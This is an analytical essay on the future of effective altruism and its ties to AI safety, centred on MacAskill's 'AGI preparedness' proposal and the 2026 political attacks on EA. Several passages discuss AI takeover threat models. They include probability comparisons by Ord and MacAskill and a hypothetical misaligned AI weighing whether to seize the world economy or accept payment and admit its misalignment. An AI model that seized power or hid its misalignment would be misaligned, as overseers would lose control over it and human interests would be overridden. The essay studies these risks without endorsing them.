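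In 2025 a forum user called Mjreard developed this into a fuller argument in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. Mjreard accepted that some AI safety groups may need to drop EA's name to win allies who dislike moral philosophy, but saw a danger in how such a group might then develop. It plays down ethics and extinction to win over able recruits and officials. It takes up safer, more respectable questions, and its reputation grows. Its leaders plan to use that influence on existential risk once a good opportunity appears. By then, many of the staff may never have thought about the original goal, and the founders may have lost the habit of doing so.

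A commenter described how this could happen even to well-meaning people, who might keep gathering influence without ever deciding it was time to use it. Each new hire might shift an organisation's values a little, until the people who cared most about existential risk left. The commenter thought status was the most likely cause. People gain respect among effective altruists by reducing existential risk, but in Washington or the technology industry they gain it by doing prestigious work on whatever is in the news.

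Mjreard's example was an introductory course from BlueDot, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work. The course's most accessible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright, the exploitation of workers, privacy, social isolation and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers that worried Mjreard. More than once, Mjreard had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone considered AI an existential risk. They had impressive credentials, and an AI safety organisation might well have hired them.

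A few conversations are weak evidence, and the essay's opening account of a retreat where hardly anyone was vegetarian or knew much about effective giving is partly fictional. The example is also out of date. After the public warnings of autumn 2026, few people are likely to finish a course on AI risk without hearing about extinction, and Kairos finds that far more applicants now understand the danger of losing control of AI.

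The broader worry is what people do after they join. When Kairos announced its funding, a commenter asked how it would stop its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. An organiser who knows Kairos's programmes but does not work there replied that it screens for people who care about making AI go well. The organiser added that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because the safety field is so much smaller. If a field of 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers gained 50 of each, the ratio would fall from nine to one to about six to one. But the commenter argued that companies may need safety researchers to release more powerful models, in which case a better ratio could mean faster progress. He wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

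A recruit with strong moral reasons might find it easier to leave such a job. But EA's philosophy has not kept its followers out of AI companies, and they disagree about whether to work there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from EA's largest funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. People who share his principles would disagree about whether the move is a good way to reduce the risk or an example of the drift that Mjreard describes.

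### The attacks of 2026

EA's bad reputation became a political issue in September 2026. The US Department of War tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. eNCA reported that a White House memo accused EA of preferring "shrimp over families", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations with ties to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presents a network of political committees, charities, research groups and advocates as evidence of a premeditated campaign. Most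 political causes have such a network, and its existence does not show whether the warnings are true.

If EA's name were badly hurting AI safety with the public, these attacks should have made people less worried about AI. Instead, Nolan and Forlini found that public hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll cannot show what people would have thought without the attacks. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported a similar reversal in campaign money in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of funds.

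The EA name may do more damage among officials. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who called EA's ideology "dangerous", was also given the job of setting up a federal system for reporting AI incidents. A researcher with years of EA work on her CV might reasonably doubt that his office would hire her or take her advice. Distance from EA is clearly useful to people who want to work in this administration.

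Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wrote that EA had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and he wanted "humanists" to take the lead. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, had already accused utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so hostility to ideas common in EA now comes from inside the AI safety field too. Williams's humanists would need different values as well as different institutions, which is a much bigger break than MacAskill proposed.

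Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been in EA since about 2017, thinks people are judging the movement by its loudest minority. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) pointed to EA's work on malaria, lead poisoning and housing, and wrote that most people she knows in AI safety work on narrow problems such as computer chips and cybersecurity. Only one wing of the field puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 50%. She suspects that many in that wing privately think the chance is smaller and express certainty to spur action, but she bases this serious accusation on conversations, which are weak evidence for it.

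Olvera also observed that AI safety is already becoming a separate movement in practice, because many people now join out of concern about AI rather than because of EA. If she is right about the loud minority, a complete split would help EA more than AI safety. The people who expect extinction would mostly go with AI safety, and critics could no longer compare them with the 340,000 lives GiveWell's donors have saved.

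### Would a formal split change anyone's mind?

Critics mostly trace connections to EA through people, money and personal history, which an announcement would not change. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", partly because Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists. Amodei has since distanced himself from EA, to little effect. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading advocate of EA who also works there.

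The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) attributes the publicity to an EA network that Coxon had belonged to before he worked for any AI company. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) goes further and relabels the whole rationalist community "the EA formation". That label covers people who have never called themselves effective altruists, so they could not shed it by leaving EA.

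AI safety's financial ties to EA are easier to trace than its social ones. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that EA's giving increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Kairos would be an easy target for this criticism, since it is an offshoot of CEA and now depends on $50 million from EA's largest funder. If its student groups denied any link with EA, a campus reporter could quickly disprove it, and the denial would look worse than the link. It would be safer for them to recruit under the name of AI safety and be open about who funds them.

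New donors might not satisfy Williams either. An EA Forum writer has argued that Anthropic's employees could shape the field without intending to. They share a social network, sources of information and a financial interest in the company, so groups that criticise it may receive little of their money. An AI safety movement that separated from EA and relied on those donors would be closer to the industry.

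Concern about AI outside EA's circles answers these critics better than a change of name would. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Rao's readers may discount Alexander's own views because he is a prominent rationalist, but they can't as easily discount the researchers'. Many of Kairos's new applicants also came because of recent news about AI and have no history in EA that critics could uncover, though for now they are among the most junior people in the field.

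## MacAskill's proposal: a wider mission for the arrival of AGI

By autumn 2025, AI safety had its own student groups, fellowships and donors, much as William MacAskill had suggested two years earlier. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, first drafted as a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, he asked what this left for EA to do.

MacAskill disliked two views he had encountered about EA's future. Many people who work full-time on AI safety treated EA as a legacy movement. The most charitable version of this view is that EA noticed how much AI would matter about ten years before everyone else, and that people who have found the key problem of their time no longer need a method for finding it. Others wanted EA to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

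MacAskill's "third way" is for EA to take on, as a major focus but far from its only one, helping the world through the transition to a society with AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, had already argued that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. Societies would then face new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral concern. They argue that aligning AI would not solve all these problems, and that people cannot leave all of them to future AI systems. They call work on the full range of problems "AGI preparedness".

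MacAskill gave rough figures for the change. About half of EA's online debate would concern the AGI transition. At least 30% of the material in its courses would cover topics outside the "classic" causes of global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity. About 15% of people in EA would work mainly outside those four causes, rising to 30% or more, and at least half would consider moving into such work within a few years. He qualified the figures with a "maybe" and did not derive them. Since most people would stay in the classic causes, the proposal would change EA's discussions much faster than its members' work.

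### The problems he wants to add

MacAskill's essay lists eleven new areas. One is AI character, which includes whether a model should simply follow all instructions except harmful ones, or have some virtues of its own. Others are the welfare of AI systems and their economic and political rights. He also wants people to work on the risk of AI-assisted coups. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that once human labour is worth little, whoever can pay for the most computing power will also have the most thinking at their disposal. Gradual disempowerment is a slower danger, in which people lose influence without any AI seizing power. Space governance covers who may claim resources beyond Earth.

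His first reason for the third way is that these areas together matter at least as much as technical alignment and biosecurity, but far fewer people work on them. Unlike AI safety, many of them have almost no way for newcomers to enter the field.

Commenters doubted that all of these causes are so neglected. Several organisations already defend democracy, and AI ethicists outside EA were working on some of these questions first. These objections are much weaker for AI rights or space governance. Someone else pointed out that a longer list of causes makes comparing them more valuable, and that it would be surprising if every cause deserved a place on it. MacAskill expects some to prove "damp squibs", but he is confident that others won't.

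A researcher on gradual disempowerment, one of the eleven areas, worried that EA attracts people who reason about consequences for individuals, while some of these problems concern cultures and institutions. The researcher would probably not press a button that doubled the number of people in the field by adding newcomers of that kind. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only hub, but that almost nobody else was doing the work, and that early alignment research had also come almost entirely from EA and the rationalists. The analogy is fair, though it doesn't show that alignment research was better for having started that way.

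The biggest practical difficulty, as MacAskill acknowledged, is the shortage of jobs. He expected a period in which many people discuss the new areas, a few build organisations, and most pursue other careers until there are jobs in these areas. He compared this period to the early days of AI risk and biosecurity, in about 2014. One commenter who agreed that the problems were important still wouldn't send an ordinary recruit to work on them, because mentors are scarce, results are hard to judge, and early mistakes could push a young field in a bad direction.

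Funding was a smaller obstacle. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy commented on the essay that the team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. In March 2026 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, whose first suggestion is an independent organisation to test the character of AI models and check whether companies keep to their own published standards. This is specific enough for a founder to start on, but not yet much help to a graduate who needs a paid job.

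### A movement adrift

MacAskill's second reason is that EA has run short of new ideas. He found the EA Forum "pretty underwhelming" and thought LessWrong was a much better place to get a serious response to a blog post. He also thought that most of the people who once led EA's debates had stopped taking part. He hoped the new areas would bring them back, because they are full of unanswered questions. He thought a forum could remain either active or stagnant, since good writers go where other good writers are, and LessWrong had recovered from a similar decline.

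One reader suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument began with EA's troubles and what would help EA, when the only reason to care about EA is the good it does. An academic added that much of the best writing had moved to magazines and journals, where editors check it and more people read it. A quiet forum may therefore not mean that EA's ideas are in decline.

Nick Laing made the broadest objection, that EA should be judged by what it does. He listed recent successes, including progress against factory farming, new charities that won support outside EA, and the $310 million that GiveWell raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He wrote that large organisations take decades to build, and that people who have spent years gaining skills in one cause should be slow to leave it for the next idea.

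MacAskill answered that EA aims to do the most good, so doing a lot of good is not enough. He argued that social movements tend to become attached to old priorities, as when environmentalists still oppose nuclear power. He also expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, in which case priorities that were right before that period would probably be wrong during it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks EA can stop looking for causes. But Laing's examples weaken the argument about old priorities, because they show that a movement short of new ideas can still accomplish a great deal.

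MacAskill blamed part of the silence on a "PR mentality" that set in after FTX, when people began to ask what was good for EA's brand before asking what was true. He argued that EA would be controversial whatever it did, so it might as well speak plainly. The attacks of September 2026 confirmed his prediction of controversy, but they also make it harder to believe that more controversy does little harm, at least to people who need officials to listen to them.

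### EA's habits of mind inside AI safety

The third reason came from readers of MacAskill's draft. They said that even within AI safety, people with an EA outlook achieve far more than other researchers, because they look at the whole problem, notice what nobody is doing, and work on that. Some also make large personal sacrifices. MacAskill mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up much of his family's wealth to speak freely.

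Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours made a fuller case in a September 2025 memo for the same forum, expressing her own view. She argued that nobody yet knows which efforts to make AGI go well will work, so the people involved have to keep thinking and be ready to change course. AI will also raise moral questions to which common sense has never been applied, such as what people owe to digital minds. And the industry holds so much money and power that people need a community that rewards them for doing right when it is unprofitable. She thought EA met all these needs, though imperfectly. In her view, the rationalists care more about accurate thinking than about doing good, and the professional AI safety community seldom reopens basic questions. Mjreard had a similar fear about organisations that put respectability first.

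She considered several objections to her own argument. The field may need less independent thinking now that research agendas are taking shape. She replied that people had only recently noticed some dangers, including AI-assisted coups. People can behave well without reasoning explicitly about morality, but she thought this works best in familiar situations, where experience has trained their instincts. A new movement designed for AGI might do better than EA, but she thought it would take a long time to build and would probably fail.

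In a comment on the memo, an anonymous attendee thought EA's courses do most of their good by finding people who already share EA's way of thinking and connecting them, and that teaching the concepts achieves little. Koehler's side of the discussion disagreed. If the attendee is right, rewriting 30% of the curriculum would change EA less than MacAskill hopes, unless the new topics attract different people.

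Eli Rose, who funded recruitment for both AI safety and EA at Open Philanthropy, agreed with Koehler. Rose judged that EAs in AI safety were still "person-for-person outperforming", for example in founding useful research agendas. Rose was well placed to compare them with others, but also says EA is the motive for the work. Many of MacAskill's own examples were too sensitive to publish, so he instead quoted a list of prominent people with some connection to EA, including the researchers Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris. EA paid for much of the field's early growth, so its people would be prominent even if they were no better than anyone else. A fair test would compare them with researchers of similar talent and experience from outside EA, but nobody has published such a comparison.

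### More people or a better culture?

MacAskill thinks EA has recently concentrated on growth and neglected what he calls cultivation, meaning improvements in how well it uses the people and money it has. A footnote to the essay puts the idea as a formula from growth economics:

V = A K^a L^(1−a)

V is the good EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters relative to labour. MacAskill puts it below 0.5, at least for work on existential risk and the long-run future.

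Because A multiplies everything else, a better culture is worth more to a larger movement. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, money quadruples, and labour grows by half. The extra money multiplies output by 4^0.4, or about 1.74, and the extra labour multiplies it by 1.5^0.6, or about 1.28, so output becomes about 2.2 times as large. A 10% improvement in A raises output by 10% whatever the movement's size, so it now adds about 2.2 times as much output as it would have before.

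An extra recruit becomes more valuable too, by about 1.5 times, because each person now has more money to work with. An extra dollar loses almost half its value. On these numbers, there is a stronger case for moving effort into culture from fundraising than from recruitment.

The formula also leaves out the effort needed to improve A. Changing the habits of a large movement is probably harder than changing those of a small one, and if the effort needed also rose 2.2 times, growth would give no new reason to favour culture. MacAskill separately argues that work on culture brings results sooner, since recruitment and fundraising usually take years. That strengthens his case if AGI is near and people can change a culture quickly.

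It is also not obvious what would raise A. A former organiser of Northwestern University's EA group thought EA had the wrong remedy, because most people stop gaining much from new ideas after a few years. The organiser wanted EA to copy churches, with buildings, rituals and more respect for the people who run local groups, and to have clear ways to hold its leaders to account. The organiser also wrote that EA changed nothing after FTX. That is too strong, but accountability is as much a part of A as lively debate.

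### Students who start now

MacAskill's most original point about recruitment concerns timing. He supposed that a typical member of a university EA group is 20 and needs about three years before contributing much to AI safety, so someone recruited in 2025 would begin in about 2028. That would leave a few years of useful work if AGI arrived around his median date, but almost none if it arrived sooner, even though extra alignment researchers would be needed most in that case.

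Many of the other problems would remain open after alignment had succeeded or failed, and they matter more if AGI comes late, because a takeover would be less likely. Students also have time to think hard about strange ideas. MacAskill concluded that campuses had probably gone too far in replacing EA groups with AI safety groups, though he admitted that the argument was not yet conclusive.

But the same delay applies to the new areas. A student who joined a group in autumn 2026 would be ready in about 2029, and by then companies may have made some of the important decisions about AI character. The argument is strongest for questions likely to stay open longest, such as AI rights and the use of space.

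One counterargument, which MacAskill called strong, was that interest in AI safety was booming and a campus with only an EA group would miss the chance to recruit the people interested in it. The surge in applications to Kairos's training programme has since strengthened this argument. MacAskill's best guess was that a university should have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on AGI preparedness, and that AI safety groups should cover more of the new topics themselves.

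### If takeover is likely, or AGI is very close

People who expect AI to take over have the clearest reason to reject the proposal, since a society that has lost control to AI will not get to decide about space or AI rights. MacAskill granted that his first two reasons might seem very weak to them, though the philosopher Toby Ord thought MacAskill had granted too much.

Ord imagined a 90% chance of takeover and, if humanity avoids that, a 90% chance that it wastes most of the future's value. That leaves a 1% chance of a future close to the best possible. Removing either danger would raise this chance to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30%. MacAskill replied with a case less favourable to his own view, in which takeover is just as likely but the other problems waste only half of the future's value. Removing the risk of takeover would then secure 50% of the possible value, while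 halving both problems would secure 41%. He still thought a mixed strategy was better, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

Nobody can halve either one, so it is more useful to compare small reductions. In MacAskill's example, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.5% of the future's possible value, while cutting the later loss by one point gains only 0.1%. To match work on takeover, work on the new areas would have to achieve a reduction five times as large for the same effort. That is possible for very neglected problems, but it would be difficult.

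A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had a different reason for doubt. They expect superintelligence to take decisions out of human hands whether it turns out well or badly. On this view, preserving democracy matters mainly if it helps people build a friendly superintelligence. Someone who believes this can reject much of MacAskill's list even if they think the risk of takeover is fairly low.

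Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography research, feared the proposal could do harm. Protecting AI welfare may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require philosophical progress that takes decades. He thought such problems might be impossible to solve without a long pause in AI development. A movement of people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions would be reluctant to admit that and could make a pause harder to achieve.

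MacAskill answered that short delays achieve the most. He thought stretching the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year would gain at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Dai replied that this doesn't hold if several problems must all be solved. In his example, each problem starts with a 50% chance of success, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failure. With one problem, the first decade raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points and the second by only 12.5. With four problems that must all be solved, the first decade raises the chance of success from 6% to 32%, and the second raises it to 59%. So whether a long pause is worth much more than a short one depends on how many of these problems can be left unsolved, which neither of them knows.

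In February 2026 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the campaigns for a pause he had seen looked counterproductive. He argued that if companies stopped training models but kept collecting chips, progress could be even faster once someone broke the agreement. He supported tracking computing power and preparing for a pause in case evidence of danger emerged. Dai's worry applies to MacAskill to some extent, because he would rather work now on what he considers easier improvements.

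MacAskill accepted that the new work would also achieve less if AGI is only three years away. In a research note for Forethought, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), he and Mia Taylor compare cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that efforts to prevent takeover achieve the most if full automation is two to ten years away, and that other efforts to improve the future achieve the most if it is more than ten years away. They also judge outreach to students much less valuable in the 2027 case, which is now only a year away.

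The note is rough and sets aside how likely each case is, but it limits the proposal in a way the essay did not make clear. Someone who expects full automation of AI research within a few years has reason to favour work to prevent takeover, even if MacAskill is right that the other problems are just as large.

A sceptic in the comments objected from the opposite side, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The sceptic relied partly on the claim that language models had never made a new scientific discovery, which is no longer true. MacAskill had already allowed for a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years, and he treated his own focus as a five-year plan.

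### What he has said and done since

The essay mostly follows from MacAskill's 2023 view that AI safety should have its own movement, though it looks like a reversal. He had wanted EA to return to the question of how to do the most good, and AGI preparedness is his answer. The new areas are still too small to stand alone, and he thinks changing EA is more promising than starting a new movement for them. He has clearly become more tolerant of AI within EA, though, since he would now devote half of EA's public debate to the AGI transition.

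MacAskill has a stake in the outcome because he cofounded Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, according to its launch announcement, *Forethought*. The group's page *William MacAskill* lists his articles up to June 2026, and they closely follow his own advice. They include pieces on AI character, international projects to build AGI, and "viatopia", his name for a society that has not reached an ideal future but is well placed to find one. None is about how EA should organise itself.

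Some of this work would also appeal to people who worry mainly about AI takeover. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that MacAskill wants companies to make AI systems averse to risk. If an AI had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars and valued every dollar equally, it would cooperate only for a guaranteed payment of more than $500 trillion. A risk-averse AI might settle for far less and admit that it was misaligned. The new areas therefore overlap with AI safety more than his percentages suggest.

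In the same interview, he described EA as recovering. New pledges to Giving What We Can had fallen from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, but were growing by 20–30% a year again. He also discussed the recovery with another podcaster in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026).

His attitude to EA's name has been less consistent. In October 2025 he wanted experienced members to "own their EA affiliation" in public. The following February he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not making a pitch or an argument about the brand" and had no attachment to the words. He said that he believes women should vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette, and that the best outcome would be for EA's ideas to become so ordinary that the label felt quaint. However, women had won the vote before people dropped the suffragette label. Hardly anyone outside EA's circles works on AI rights yet, and the forum, courses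 and conferences that he hopes will take up the subject still use EA's name.
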